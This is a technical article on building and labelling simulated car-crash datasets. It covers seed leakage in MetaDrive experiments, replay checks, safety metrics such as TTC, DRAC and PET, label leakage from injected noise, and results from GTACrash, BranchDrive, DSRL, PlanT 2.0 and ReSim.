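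Both papers use reinforcement learning with a penalty for collisions to train policies. The new method adds CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a sentence. During training, CLIP compares pictures of the scene with descriptions such as "the car is about to crash into another vehicle". Tetteh and Fleming hoped these scores would give warning of a collision. Their main measure is the catastrophe rate, the share of episodes with a safety cost above 100. An episode continues after a collision, so the safety cost can keep growing.

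With the default pool of 100 scenarios, the remainder rule described earlier turned test seeds 10000 to 10019 into training scenarios 0 to 19. The June paper reports that policies with and without CLIP then both had catastrophe rates of about 40%. Its remedy was to enlarge the pool to 10,000 to make the test scenarios new to the policies. But 10,000 divided by 10,000 also leaves a remainder of 0, so the same seeds still became scenarios 0 to 19, which remained in the training pool. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge this in the September paper and no longer describe any of their MetaDrive tests as held out.

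The larger pool still probably reduced the overlap. Training lasted a million steps, with at most 1,000 steps per episode, so there were at least 1,000 episodes. If each episode drew a scenario at random from 10,000, a given test scenario had about a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 episodes and a 39% chance in 5,000. With a pool of 100, it would almost certainly have appeared. The real overlap is unknown because the training runs didn't record which scenarios they used.

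The papers also give different pool sizes for the June paper's strongest MetaDrive result, a fall in the catastrophe rate on Medium from 41% to 26%. The June paper reports a pool of 10,000, and the September paper reports a pool of 100.

The September paper also reports that the simulator drew new traffic at every reset, independently of the scenario number, so two tests of the same scenario could have the same map but different cars. The simulator kept some of its state between consecutive episodes, so an episode's result could depend on earlier ones.

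The final protocol fixes the traffic and starts a new simulator for every episode. It also tests each policy on 50 episodes instead of 20. The scenarios still come from the training pool.

| Setting | June, without CLIP (%) | June, with CLIP (%) | September, without CLIP (%) | September, with CLIP (%) | 95% interval for September's difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 | 35 | 14.0 | 32.7 | +5.3 to +35.3 |
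| Medium | 41 | 26 | 26.0 | 28.0 | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| Hard | 33 | 31 | 31.6 | 19.4 | −21.8 to −3.2 |

In June, the method seemed to work on Medium and make little difference on Hard. The June paper's explanation was that merging cars on Medium are visible well before a collision, while roundabouts and junctions on Hard hide them until it is too late. In September, the method helped on Hard but not on Medium, which doesn't fit that explanation. In a separate racing simulator, Tetteh and Fleming found that no CLIP score rose in the 1 to 40 steps before contact. They didn't run this check in MetaDrive.

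The September tests used newly trained policies as well as the new protocol, and ten policies per method on Hard instead of five, so the protocol may not explain the change in results. When Tetteh and Fleming trained a second set of policies in the same way as the first, its catastrophe rates differed from the first set's by 7 to 8 points on each of the three settings, which is more than half of the 12-point improvement on Hard. Some of that improvement may also come from policies that hardly drive. With CLIP, 28.6% of the episodes on Hard had no safety cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% without it.

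The June paper's result on Medium was weak even on its own data. The paper resampled individual episodes and gave an interval of −26 to −5 points for the difference. But the 100 episodes per method came from only five policies, whose catastrophe rates ranged from 15% to 60% without CLIP and from 15% to 40% with it. Treating each policy as one observation, as the September paper does, gives an interval of roughly −33 to +3 points, which includes zero.

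The same mistake could distort a crash dataset, because an expert may drive unusually well on maps it trained on, which would make its crash rate too low. MetaDrive's documentation shows how to keep the scenarios apart by using numbers 1000 to 1999 for training and 0 to 199 for testing in a separate environment. The code should also check which map loaded, for example by saving a hash (a short fingerprint) of the road layout.

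### Making the runs repeatable

Each episode needs separate seeds for the map, the traffic and the noise. The main loop can be simple:

```
for each (map_id, density, sigma), in shuffled order:
    sim = new_simulator(map_seed = map_id,
                        traffic_seed = 10000 + map_id,
                        density = density)
    noise = new_generator(seed = 20000 + map_id)
    run_episode(sim, expert, noise, sigma)
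    save_record()
    sim.close()
```

Shuffling the order of the runs prevents a fault partway through from affecting only one cell. Some simulators use a single seed for both the map and the traffic, so the builder may have to change the traffic code or save every car's starting position.

Starting a new simulator process for every episode is the safest choice, but it is slow. If each start takes 3 seconds, 10,000 starts take more than eight hours, which is longer than the driving itself. Running eight processes at once would cut this to about an hour on a computer with enough cores. MetaDrive allows only one simulator per process, so parallel runs need separate processes in any case. The builder can check whether reusing a simulator is safe by running the same 50 episodes in two different orders and comparing the results.

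Replay checks show whether the saved seeds and settings are enough to reproduce an episode. Tetteh and Fleming repeated five episodes under their final protocol and got identical rewards, costs and lengths. Five repeats would reveal a fault that affects every episode, but they would have a 59% chance of missing one that affects a tenth of episodes. If 100 randomly chosen episodes all replay without a mismatch, the share of faulty episodes is probably below about 3%. The replays should include crashes and run in a different order from the original episodes, ideally on another computer.

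### What to record for each episode

| Record | Example or contents | Why another team needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Cell and batch | Density 0.3, σ 0.005 rad, first batch | To keep planned runs apart from later, targeted ones |
| Seeds | Map 217, traffic 10217, noise 20217 | To run the episode again |
| Map that loaded | Hash of the road layout | To catch errors like the one in MetaDrive |
| Expert | Exact version and its training scenarios | To tell whether the map was new to it |
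| Software | Versions of the simulator and other code, full configuration file | To rebuild the same simulation |
| Main settings | Traffic mode, step length, time limit, correlation time, maximum steering angle | To compare the data with other datasets |
| Every step | Expert's action, noise, final action, position and speed of every vehicle | To study the episode without the simulator |
| Outcome | How the episode ended, when, what the ego vehicle hit, distance driven | To calculate rates per episode and per kilometre |
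| Traffic conditions | Measured density, mean speed | To study how crashes depend on traffic |
| Replay check | Not done, matched or failed | To judge how far to trust the record |

Saving the noise values as well as the noise seed is worthwhile because a later version of a software library may produce different numbers from the same seed. Storage is seldom a problem. A one-minute episode with 40 vehicles, ten steps per second and six 4-byte numbers per vehicle at each step takes about 0.6 MB, so all 10,000 episodes fit in 6 GB.

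The dataset should include the episodes that ended safely and list any that failed because of a software error. Without the safe episodes, nobody can recalculate the crash rates. If the simulator tends to fail during violent collisions, leaving out the failed episodes would make the rates too low.

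## Turning the runs into labelled data

The runs leave a record of every step and outcome, but the builder has to add labels before anyone can train or test a model on it. Labels are the answers the model should learn to give, and one crash can have several.

| Label | Example | Useful for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash or no crash, per episode | Crash | Crash rates, comparing drivers | Doesn't show when the danger began |
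| Danger at each moment | A crash follows within 2 s | Warning models | Depends on noise still to come |
| Time remaining | 1.3 s until contact | Warnings that leave time to brake | Unknown if the episode ends safely |
| Crash type | Sideswipe during a lane change | Checking variety | Some crashes fit two types |
| Severity | Speed difference of 3 m/s at contact | Giving serious crashes more weight | A near miss has no impact to measure |
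| Responsible party | Ego vehicle, because of noise | Removing crashes that faulty traffic caused | Needs reruns or traffic rules |

Labelling simulated crashes with the types used in real crash records makes the two easier to compare later. Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *CrashAgent*, sorted 32,640 American crash reports into collisions between vehicles, collisions with objects and single-vehicle crashes, each with subtypes. They also distinguish the road user who started a crash from the one at fault under traffic rules, and test their conclusions by changing the scenario. In the earlier lane-change example, the noise and the braking car ahead may both have been necessary for the crash, so recording the result of each rerun is safer than recording a single verdict on fault.

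Severity can mean how likely an encounter was to end in a collision or how bad the collision would have been. *Surrogate Safety Measures From Traffic Simulation Models*, Gettman and Head's report for the US Federal Highway Administration, separates the two. A low time to collision (TTC) suggests that a collision was likely, and a large speed difference suggests that it would have been bad. A likely collision can still be minor, such as when one car is about to bump another in a slow queue.

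### Required deceleration and post-encroachment time

Safety metrics can supply danger labels without a human annotator, as *Ozone* (2026) describes for recorded traffic. Time-to-collision (TTC) is a poor choice on its own, so two other metrics are also useful.

Required deceleration, often written DRAC, is the constant braking that would just stop a follower from hitting a leader that keeps its speed and path. *The impact of the following vehicles behaviors on the car following behaviors* (2025) gives the usual formula:

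$$\mathrm{DRAC} = \frac{(v_F - v_L)^2}{2g}, \qquad v_F > v_L$$

where $g$ is the gap. If the follower is no faster than the leader, DRAC is zero. Since TTC is the gap divided by the closing speed, DRAC also equals the closing speed divided by twice the TTC. At the same TTC, a faster approach needs harder braking.

Some papers leave out the 2, which doubles every value. They include *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* (2026) and *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026). The second paper counts a moment as critical above thresholds of 2 to 5 m/s². If its code matches its printed formula, those thresholds are really 1 to 2.5 m/s², which is fairly ordinary braking.

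Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving the area where two paths cross and the other reaching it. It measures what happened, so it needs no assumption about speed or direction. Salah, Li and Wang (2026) point out in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* that this also means PET is known only after the event. It is therefore suitable as a label but not as an input to a warning model.

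The three measures can rank the same encounters quite differently:

| Encounter | TTC | Required deceleration | PET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue: gap of 2.8 m, closing at 2 m/s | 1.4 s | 0.7 m/s² | Paths don't cross |
| Motorway: gap of 50 m, closing at 25 m/s | 2.0 s | 6.3 m/s² | Paths don't cross |
| Junction: the other car clears the crossing area when the ego vehicle is 9 m away at 15 m/s | None | None | 0.6 s |

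A TTC threshold of 1.5 s would flag only the queue, where gentle braking is enough. It would miss the motorway case, where the driver has to brake almost as hard as the tyres allow. At the junction, TTC is undefined throughout because the two cars just miss each other at constant speeds. They would have collided if the other car had hesitated for little more than half a second.

PET also leaves some encounters unmeasured. *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) gives PET only for people who crossed in front of the vehicle, whereas TTC could also cover someone who stopped just short of the vehicle's path.

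PET is also easy to compute wrongly. FHWA's report defines it as above, but its step-by-step instructions measure PET from the moment the approaching car begins to brake. Suppose that car starts braking at 1.0 s, the crossing car clears the area at 2.5 s, and the braking car arrives at 3.6 s. PET is then 1.1 s by the definition but 2.6 s by the instructions.

For sideswipes, the builder can use a two-dimensional TTC, which predicts where the outlines of both vehicles will be and finds the first moment they overlap. The simulator provides the exact sizes and headings this requires. *hia-gat* (2026) uses separate measures for rear-end and sideswipe conflicts, and ignores following vehicles that are closing at less than 0.5 ft/s (0.15 m/s), so that creeping queues don't count as conflicts.

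The builder can check any threshold against the simulated crashes by counting how often a crash followed a flagged moment within a few seconds, and how many crashes had no flagged moment before them.

### Labelling one crash frame by frame

Suppose the lane-change crash happens 42.0 s into an episode recorded at ten frames per second. The builder first chooses a prediction horizon, which is how far ahead the model should warn of a crash. Here the horizon is 2 s, and the model's input is the past second of driving.

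| Time (s) | Frames | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.9 | 10 | Use only as history |
| 1.0 to 37.9 | 370 | Label as safe |
| 38.0 to 39.9 | 20 | Leave out of training as ambiguous |
| 40.0 to 41.9 | 20 | Label as dangerous (the positive window) |
| 42.0 onwards | The rest | Remove |

Danger may already be building in the ambiguous frames, and labelling them safe would penalise a model for warning early. Frames after the impact have to be removed because a car that is spinning or wedged against another is too easy to recognise. If a simulation continues after a collision, these frames could outnumber the useful ones.

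Human judgement gives some idea of how long the positive window should be. Moura, Zhu and Zvitia (2025), in *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge*, asked ten annotators to mark the earliest moment when an attentive person could tell that a dangerous event was coming. Because the answers varied widely, the dataset uses the second-latest of the ten. That moment came an average of 1.6 s before the collision or near-collision, and never more than 4.5 s before.

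These marks were missing from Nexar's test clips, so *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation* (2026) placed the start of danger 2.0 s before each accident. A fixed window is a sensible start, but going by Nexar's average, about the first 0.4 s (four frames in twenty) would come before most people could see a problem.

In a simulator, the builder can also find the last moment when the crash was avoidable. The builder reruns the episode several times and turns off the noise at a different time in each run. If the expert avoids the crash when the noise stops at 41.2 s but not when it stops at 41.3 s, a warning at 41.3 s or later would not have helped this expert.

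A deeper problem with labelling a moment by what happened next is that two identical moments can get opposite labels, because whether a crash follows depends partly on noise that the simulator has not drawn yet. With a correlation time of 1 s, noise values 2 s apart have a correlation of only 0.14.

A better label is the probability of a crash. To estimate it, the builder continues the episode from the same moment 20 times with fresh noise and counts the crashes. If seven of the 20 runs crash, the label is 0.35, give or take about 0.2. Doing this for every frame would take too much computation, but a few hundred moments labelled this way would make a good test set.

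### When an episode ends early

A car that reaches its destination at 50.0 s without crashing might have crashed at 50.5 s if the simulation had continued. With a 2 s horizon, the last 2 s of the episode therefore have no valid label, a problem statisticians call censoring. The dataset's builder can drop those frames or let the simulation run a few seconds past the destination.

The correct time-remaining label at 45.0 s is "more than 5 s", so training should penalise a prediction of 3 s but not one of 8 s. Filling in a large number such as 999 would train the model to predict a false time.

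Other endings need different treatment:

- If the ego vehicle leaves the road, the builder should label that as a separate outcome, since the seconds before it were not safe driving.
- If the ego vehicle gets blocked, a few seconds of standing still are enough. Thousands of identical stationary frames would make safe driving look easy to recognise.
- If the software fails, the frames within one horizon of the failure have no valid label.

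Crash episodes also tend to be shorter than safe ones, so a model could guess a frame's label from its time. *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (Zhou, 2026) compares the time annotations in ten dashcam datasets. In one of them, DAD, the accident is always in the last 10 frames of a 100-frame clip, so a model could learn to raise the alarm near the end. Moura and colleagues reduced this problem in Nexar's test set by giving each safe video a fake event time near its middle, where real events usually occur in the other videos. Someone building a simulated dataset can pick safe moments with the same distribution of elapsed times as the crashes.

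### How noise can give away the answer

In the invented experiment from the previous section, noise was present in 406 of the 415 crashes. If all the examples of safe driving come from noise-free episodes, a classifier could catch 98% of the crashes with no false alarms just by detecting noise, without learning anything about traffic.

Including the noisy episodes that ended safely helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random crash episode gets a higher score than a random safe one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, while a classifier that outputs only the noise scale would get 0.74 on the full set of 10,000 episodes.

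Matching removes this advantage. For every crash, the builder picks four safe episodes with the same density and noise scale. Even the most dangerous cell has enough safe episodes, with 328 for its 72 crashes. Noise scale and density then each give an AUC of 0.5 on their own.

Even at the same noise scale, crashes tend to follow unusually large steering errors. A model that predicted a crash after every swerve, even into an empty lane, would do fairly well. The safe examples should therefore include moments just after equally large errors that did no harm.

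The model's inputs should exclude the expert's intended action, because subtracting it from the final action gives the noise (apart from clipping). Whether to include the final steering angle is harder to decide, because a real car has access to it. Training one model with the steering angle and one without it shows how much the results depend on it.

Another safeguard is to leave some types of noise out of training. For example, a model trained on Ornstein-Uhlenbeck steering noise can be tested on held errors and delayed braking. If it warns well only about crashes that follow the noise it was trained on, it has probably learned to recognise that noise.

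Finally, the builder can train a small model to predict the noise scale from the same observations, using only safe episodes. With five scales, guessing is right about 20% of the time. Some success above that is unavoidable, because stronger noise moves the car more. If the small model is right 80% of the time, the next step is to run the warning model on noisy drives with no traffic. Collision alarms on those drives would mean the warning model is reacting to the noise.

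### How GTACrash repaired its automatic labels

GTACrash, an early dataset of simulated crashes, had initial labels that were often wrong. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2019) built it for *Crash to Not Crash* by controlling the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The player's car followed its lane at a constant speed. At random times, the software chose between two modes with equal probability. In one, all the vehicles drove normally. In the other, a random nearby vehicle went out of control and usually hit the player's car, which took no evasive action. After a collision, the software saved 20 images from the preceding 2 s.

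After 72 hours on one computer, the dataset had 7,720 accident scenes and 3,661 non-accident scenes. Each sample was three consecutive images with a box around one vehicle, labelled positive if that vehicle went on to hit the player's car. This produced 128,347 positive samples and 623,173 negative ones.

Many positive samples showed nothing dangerous. In one example, the car follows its lane normally, and only its later simulated path leads to a collision. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the game's simple driving rules, which produce movements people would not expect. The same problem arises when noise added later causes a crash, because the earlier frames contain no sign of it.

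To correct the labels, Kim and colleagues read each vehicle's position, heading, speed, acceleration and turning rate from the game, then predicted its path by assuming constant acceleration and turning rate. A sample stayed positive only if this path met that of the player's car. For example, a car driving straight in the next lane became negative, while one already turning towards the player stayed positive.

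The test set contained 61 accident scenes and 50 non-accident scenes from real dashcam videos on YouTube. The best classifier trained on a similar number of real scenes had an AUC of 0.877. Training on GTACrash with the original labels gave 0.909, and the repaired labels raised this to 0.915. With so few test accidents, the gain from the repair could be due to chance.

The advantage of training on GTACrash rather than real data was clearest 1.6 to 1.8 s before the crash, when the classifier trained on GTACrash missed at least 18.5% fewer dangerous vehicles at a fixed false alarm rate of 15%. In the last 0.8 s, a much simpler classifier that used only the size of the vehicle's bounding box did best, because the dangerous vehicle usually looks biggest by then. A high score on the final frames is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned how traffic behaves.

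A classifier trained on GTACrash could use a shortcut much like the one with noise. The software saved out-of-control driving only when it ended in a crash, so the classifier could learn to detect erratic cars without determining whether they were on a collision course. The repaired labels may help a little, since an erratic car whose predicted path misses the player becomes a negative example. The dataset also contains no crashes in which the car ahead suddenly stops.

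The project page from KAIST (2018), the South Korean university where the team worked, lists the original and repaired labels in the data files, so researchers can compare them. It also records that the team fixed bugs in the dataset in March 2019. Results from before and after that date may not be comparable.

### BranchDrive's thirteen futures from one history

A dataset can avoid some of these problems by continuing the same drive in several ways. *BranchDrive* (Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon, 2026) did this in CARLA. An expert with access to the exact simulator state first drove a whole route. The software then found a point just before the expert responded to a hazard, such as a blocked lane. It reran the route twelve times with the same settings and seed, each time replacing the expert's driving at that point for 2.5 s before returning control to the expert.

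BranchDrive's twelve interventions were accelerating straight ahead, braking, steering left and steering right, each at three strengths. The steering commands were 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 of the maximum steering angle. If that maximum is CARLA's default of 70 degrees, even the weakest command is 0.06 rad, three times the highest noise scale in the invented experiment. The interventions are deliberate manoeuvres, much stronger than a small persistent error.

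One expert drive and its twelve variations form a branch group. The data came from 24,116 attempted runs, and Khanzada and colleagues kept only the groups that passed a series of checks:

| Check | Groups left |
|---|---|
| Group found in the data | 2,467 |
| All thirteen versions present | 1,751 |
| Controls applied exactly as intended | 649 |
| All required observations present | 634 |
| Reruns close enough to the original before the branch | 606 |

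The check on the controls removed the most groups. In some of the newer acceleration runs, for example, the expert had kept steering when the steering should have been zero. The dataset would have been almost three times as large if it had included every complete group. The filtering also cut the number of scenario types from 38 to nine.

Each rerun started from the beginning of the route, so small differences from the original run could build up before the branch. Khanzada and colleagues checked for this using tolerances set from the training data. In the test data, 94.6% of the reruns were within tolerance, below the target of 98%. They kept only groups in which all twelve reruns passed.

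They also tested whether classifiers could predict the intervention from the driving before the branch. With thirteen options, random guessing is right 7.69% of the time. The best of five classifiers scored 7.96%, or about 90 correct answers out of 1,131 instead of 87. The other four scored exactly 7.69%, as a classifier would if it gave the same answer every time. When they deliberately added a clue, accuracy rose to at least 96%, so the test could detect an obvious leak.

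The model had to predict what would happen during the 2.5 s after the branch. Its targets were the ego vehicle's path and six outcomes, including the smallest distance to another road user, the smallest TTC and the distance travelled. Every prediction started from the expert's original history, so the model could not use information from the separate reruns.

| Model's inputs | Average scaled error, six outcomes | Average position error (m) |
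|---|---|---|
| Intervention only | 0.609 | 4.90 |
| History only | 0.583 | 4.24 |
| History and intervention | 0.504 | 2.20 |
| Cameras, history and intervention | 0.501 | 2.53 |

Models given both the situation and the action had less than half the position error of models given only the action. Adding cameras made no significant difference to the six outcomes and made the position error worse. All the models predicted time to collision (TTC) badly, with a scaled error of about 1.10. In 115 of the 7,878 drives there was no TTC because nothing relevant was getting closer. Khanzada and colleagues left those values blank instead of treating them as safe.

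They then used the predictions to choose the best of the thirteen actions, scoring each one with equal weight on distance from others, forward progress and comfort. Always following the expert scored 0.536, the model's choices scored 0.570, and the best possible choices would have scored 0.611. The model therefore achieved almost half of the possible improvement over the expert.

However, the chosen actions were not shown to be safe. On average they brought the ego vehicle 3.3 cm closer to other road users than the expert's driving did, which broke a rule set in advance. The difference may be too small to matter, but the team had not repeated the expert's drives to measure how much the distance varies from one repeat to the next.

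Khanzada and colleagues next added a safety margin of 7.5 m, based on how much the model overestimated these distances in the validation data. This made the system too cautious to be useful, as it rejected every intervention in all 88 validation groups and always followed the expert. They didn't test the choices by driving with them in CARLA, and they hadn't validated the dataset's collision labels, so BranchDrive can't establish which actions prevent crashes.

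Its structure would still suit crashes caused by noise. A builder could pick a moment in dense traffic and continue the simulation from there once without noise and twelve times with different noise. All thirteen runs would have the same past, so nothing before the branch could reveal which ones had noise. The share that crashed would give the probability label described earlier.

### Splitting the data

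Training, validation (choosing settings) and the final test each need separate data. In the invented experiment, each of the 400 maps appears in 25 episodes. Splitting the episodes at random would put almost every test map in the training data too, often with similar traffic and the same pattern of noise.

The builder should instead assign whole maps, along with all their episodes, reruns and branches, for example 280 for training, 60 for validation and 60 for testing. The test maps would contain about 62 of the 415 crashes. The traffic and noise seeds in that experiment come from the map number, so they stay together automatically. If several maps share a noise seed, they belong in the same part. Comparing the saved hashes of the road layouts will reveal any map that ended up in two parts.

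BranchDrive groups the thirteen versions of each drive and keeps each group within one set, with 431 groups for training, 88 for validation and 87 for testing. The 606 groups came from only 167 clusters of similar routes, and Khanzada and colleagues advise anyone making a new split to keep variants of a route together as well. They treat the sample size as 606 groups rather than 7,878 drives. Frames from the same crash should likewise count as one sample, so 415 crashes with 20 dangerous frames each would yield 8,300 positive examples but a sample size of 415.

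A second test set, also on unseen maps, uses an unfamiliar type of noise to show whether a model performs poorly on new roads or under new disturbances.

### A datasheet checklist

A datasheet is a short document that tells other people how a dataset was made and what it suits. For crashes made with noise, it should include:

- the intended uses, and uses to avoid, such as estimating real crash rates
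- the versions of the simulator, traffic model and expert, with the expert's crash rate without noise
- the number of episodes and crashes for each density, noise type, noise scale and correlation time
- the definitions of a crash and a near miss, with formulas and thresholds
- the frame rate, prediction horizon, positive window and ambiguous period, and the treatment of episodes that ended early
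- the number of runs attempted, and how many each check removed
- the inputs that a real car would have, and those that only a simulator can supply
- the code for missing values, such as TTC when no vehicle is getting closer
- the number of maps, branch groups and crashes in each part of the split
- the results of the replay checks and of the test that predicts the noise scale
- the original labels alongside any corrected ones, with a dated list of fixes
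- known gaps, such as too few crashes in which an inattentive driver hits the ego vehicle from behind.

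## What models learn from the data

The closest evidence on the value of crash data generated with noise comes from datasets made using some of the same methods. One came from varying the traffic and the ego driver's aggressiveness in MetaDrive, and another from replacing an expert's driving with random manoeuvres in CARLA. Two more contain failures of trained driving networks, recorded without adding any noise.

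### Training safer policies

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy only on a fixed collection of recorded drives. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, released DSRL, a benchmark that includes nine MetaDrive datasets, one for each combination of three road difficulties (easy, medium and hard) and three traffic densities (sparse, mean and dense). Each dataset has 1,000 trajectories. The IDM drove the ego vehicle, with parameters that made it more aggressive in some drives than in others (the "changed parameters" disturbance described earlier).

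Each step has a single cost label that covers collisions, leaving the road and speeding. The files don't record which of these caused the cost, so the label alone doesn't show whether a drive with a cost included a crash.

DSRL's "density filter" removes trajectories whose total reward and total cost are close to those of many others; "density" here doesn't refer to traffic. Its filter for "noise level" relabels some high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward without changing the driving itself. Because the density filter removes more of the common kinds of trajectory than the rare ones, the share of high-cost trajectories in the data doesn't show how often the aggressive drivers produced them.

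Liu and colleagues trained several kinds of policy on the datasets and tested them in MetaDrive. In the averages below, reward runs roughly from 0 (the lowest total recorded for a task) to 1 (the highest), and a cost of 1 is the permitted limit.

| Method | Use of the cost labels | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy all trajectories | None | 0.42 | 2.06 |
| Copy only safe trajectories | Discards drives above the limit | 0.18 | 0.58 |
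| CDT | Takes a target reward and cost as inputs | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| CPQ | Penalises costly or unfamiliar actions | −0.06 | 0.06 |

The policy trained to imitate all the drives learned the bad driving along with the good, and its cost was twice the limit. Imitating only the safe drives brought the average cost within the limit but lost more than half of the reward. On one dataset, hard roads with sparse traffic, the cost was still 3.25 times the limit.

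Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) earned as much reward as the policy that copied everything, and stayed within the limit on average. This suggests that bad drives are worth keeping if the policy can tell them from good ones. But CDT is a different kind of network, so the labels may not explain the whole improvement. CPQ had almost no cost because it made hardly any progress, like the slow policies described earlier.

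More recent methods keep the cost lower. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on the same nine datasets. It set a limit of 5 cost points per episode, whereas the 2023 tests averaged results over limits of 10, 20 and 40.

| Method | Reward | Cost (limit = 1) | Datasets within the limit |
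|---|---|---|---|
| Copy all trajectories | 0.40 | 3.21 | 0 of 9 |
| CDT | 0.25 | 1.45 | 4 of 9 |
| LSPC | 0.59 | 1.22 | 3 of 9 |
| FISOR | 0.36 | 0.25 | 9 of 9 |
| FOCAL | 0.35 | 0.70 | 9 of 9 |

*Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces LSPC, which trains one network to generate actions that look safe in the data and a second to pick rewarding ones from among them. LSPC has the best reward in the table, but its cost is slightly above the limit.

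FOCAL, the new method from Keswani and colleagues, first learns to estimate, for each situation and action, whether the car can still avoid a violation. If it can, training pushes the policy towards more reward, and if it can't, towards a smaller violation. While driving, FOCAL generates several possible actions, drops those it predicts will lead to a violation, and takes the most rewarding of the rest. The training data must include drives with violations, because otherwise FOCAL would learn to rate every action as safe.

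On the driving data, FOCAL did not clearly improve on the older FISOR, which earned about the same reward with roughly a third of the safety cost. FOCAL is faster, taking 1.4 seconds for 1,000 steps on a simulated walking robot, compared with about 18 seconds for FISOR.

A policy can pass this test and still crash. FOCAL's average of 0.70 means 3.5 cost points per episode, and FISOR's 0.25 means 1.25. The 2023 and 2026 scores can't be compared directly, even in the same units, because the same method, copying all the trajectories, gives about 35 cost points per episode in the 2023 results and 16 in the 2026 results.

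### When the training data has no crashes

*PlanT 2.0* shows that a policy trained only on successful drives can fail to learn how to respond to a collision. The planner trained on about 500,000 samples of driving by PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert for CARLA. It generally drives well, scoring 92.4 on Bench2Drive, a benchmark of short routes where the expert scores 97.0. But after a collision it often kept accelerating and hit something else, and its training data had no examples of what to do instead. Accelerating can even help in CARLA, because a car that pushes its way free can finish the route.

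Other gaps appear before any contact. One test of PlanT 2.0 turned the ego vehicle by different amounts in scenes where oncoming traffic blocked an overtaking manoeuvre. Once the ego vehicle pointed about 10 to 15 degrees out of its lane, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed, although the oncoming cars were still there. PDM-Lite pulls out only when the road is clear, so in the training data a car at that angle nearly always had a clear road. In another test, a parked car pulled out in front of the ego vehicle. The planner slowed down as the distance shrank, but at less than 6 m it planned to drive on at 36 km/h.

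Imitating the expert also caused sideswipes. PDM-Lite passes obstacles with very little clearance, which is fine for an expert that has exact position data. A network that copies it with small errors sometimes scrapes the obstacle, usually by returning to its lane too early.

Adding noise to the expert driver could break the link in the training data between a turned car and a clear road. The noise would sometimes turn the car towards oncoming traffic, and the data would then record the expert braking or steering back. PlanT 2.0's training already included slightly shifted and rotated positions, which reduced the model's reliance on this link but didn't eliminate it. Its developers didn't retrain it on noisy drives or crashes, so whether either would help is still unknown.

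An IDM expert sets off again as soon as the lane ahead is clear, even if it has just hit another car. For a policy to learn to stop after a collision, the actions recorded after the crash have to come from an added rule, such as braking to a standstill.

### Learned simulators

A learned simulator, or world model, predicts what a car's camera will show if the car follows a given path. A model trained only on good driving tends to predict a safe future even for a path that leads off the road. To correct this, *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) combined real driving with simulated bad driving in its training data.

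The data consisted of 4 million clips from online driving videos, 85,000 from NAVSIM, a real-world dataset with recorded paths, and 88,000 from the CARLA simulator. About half of the CARLA clips were hazardous, which made up roughly 1% of all the clips. In each hazardous clip, the expert, PDM-Lite, drove for one second, then an exploration program took over for four. The program chose a turn, a forced lane change, or a full-throttle run at the vehicle ahead with the brakes disabled, and randomly varied settings such as the steering angle and speed. These maneuvers resemble the held errors described earlier, but they are much more violent and the expert had no chance to correct them.

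During training, the model always received the car's future path for the CARLA clips but only about half the time for the NAVSIM clips. Yang and colleagues reasoned that no model could predict a random swerve from the images before it. A warning model can't predict the swerve from those images either, and it can't be given the swerve as an input.

They also trained a version without the CARLA clips:

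| Test | Without CARLA clips | With CARLA clips |
|---|---|---|
| Error when given a real driver's path (lower is better) | 1.18 | 0.86 |
| Error when given no path (lower is better) | 1.47 | 1.13 |
| Score when choosing between two planners (higher is better) | 69.7 | 74.1 |

The first two tests used 540 clips from Waymo's recordings, which were not in the training data. A separate network estimated the car's path from each predicted video, and the error is the distance between that path and the real one. The same network had an error of 0.58 on the real videos, so a perfect prediction would also have an error of about 0.58.

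Neither test involved bad driving. For hazardous paths, people compared videos from several models, and ReSim received the most votes for both realism and following the path. Voters could judge whether a car appeared to leave the road as instructed, but not whether the crash would have unfolded that way, because no recording of it exists. BranchDrive could check its predictions against reruns, but only in CARLA.

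The planner test is closer to practical use. It used 300 real scenes in which one of two planners failed and the other succeeded. ReSim predicted a video for each plan, and a second network, trained on CARLA's penalties for collisions and other faults, chose between them. Each planner alone scored about 47, a simple average of the two scored 66.8, and always choosing the better plan would have scored 94.2. The system with the CARLA clips gained about a quarter of the 27.4 points between averaging and perfect choice.

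It isn't clear how much the hazardous clips contributed to these gains, because the comparison removed all the CARLA data, including the half with good driving. CARLA also supplied about half of the clips with a known path, so removing it left the model with far fewer examples of how steering changes the view. A fairer test would replace the hazardous clips with the same number of expert ones.

### Warning models

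The warning datasets closest to this method contain failures that no one caused on purpose. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, from March 2026, collected CARLA-Collide by running TransFuser++, a trained driving network, on difficult CARLA routes without added noise. The runs produced 1,521 crash clips, in which the car hit a vehicle in 1,331, a pedestrian in 55 and a fixed part of the scene in 135.

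Each clip lasts ten seconds, and the collision comes between 2.5 and 7.5 seconds in, so a model that sees the whole clip can recognise the impact instead of predicting it. The ordinary clips come from a different source, a large set of expert drives, so a model could also learn to tell TransFuser++ from the expert instead of learning what leads to a crash. Noise that appears only in crash clips can create a similar shortcut.

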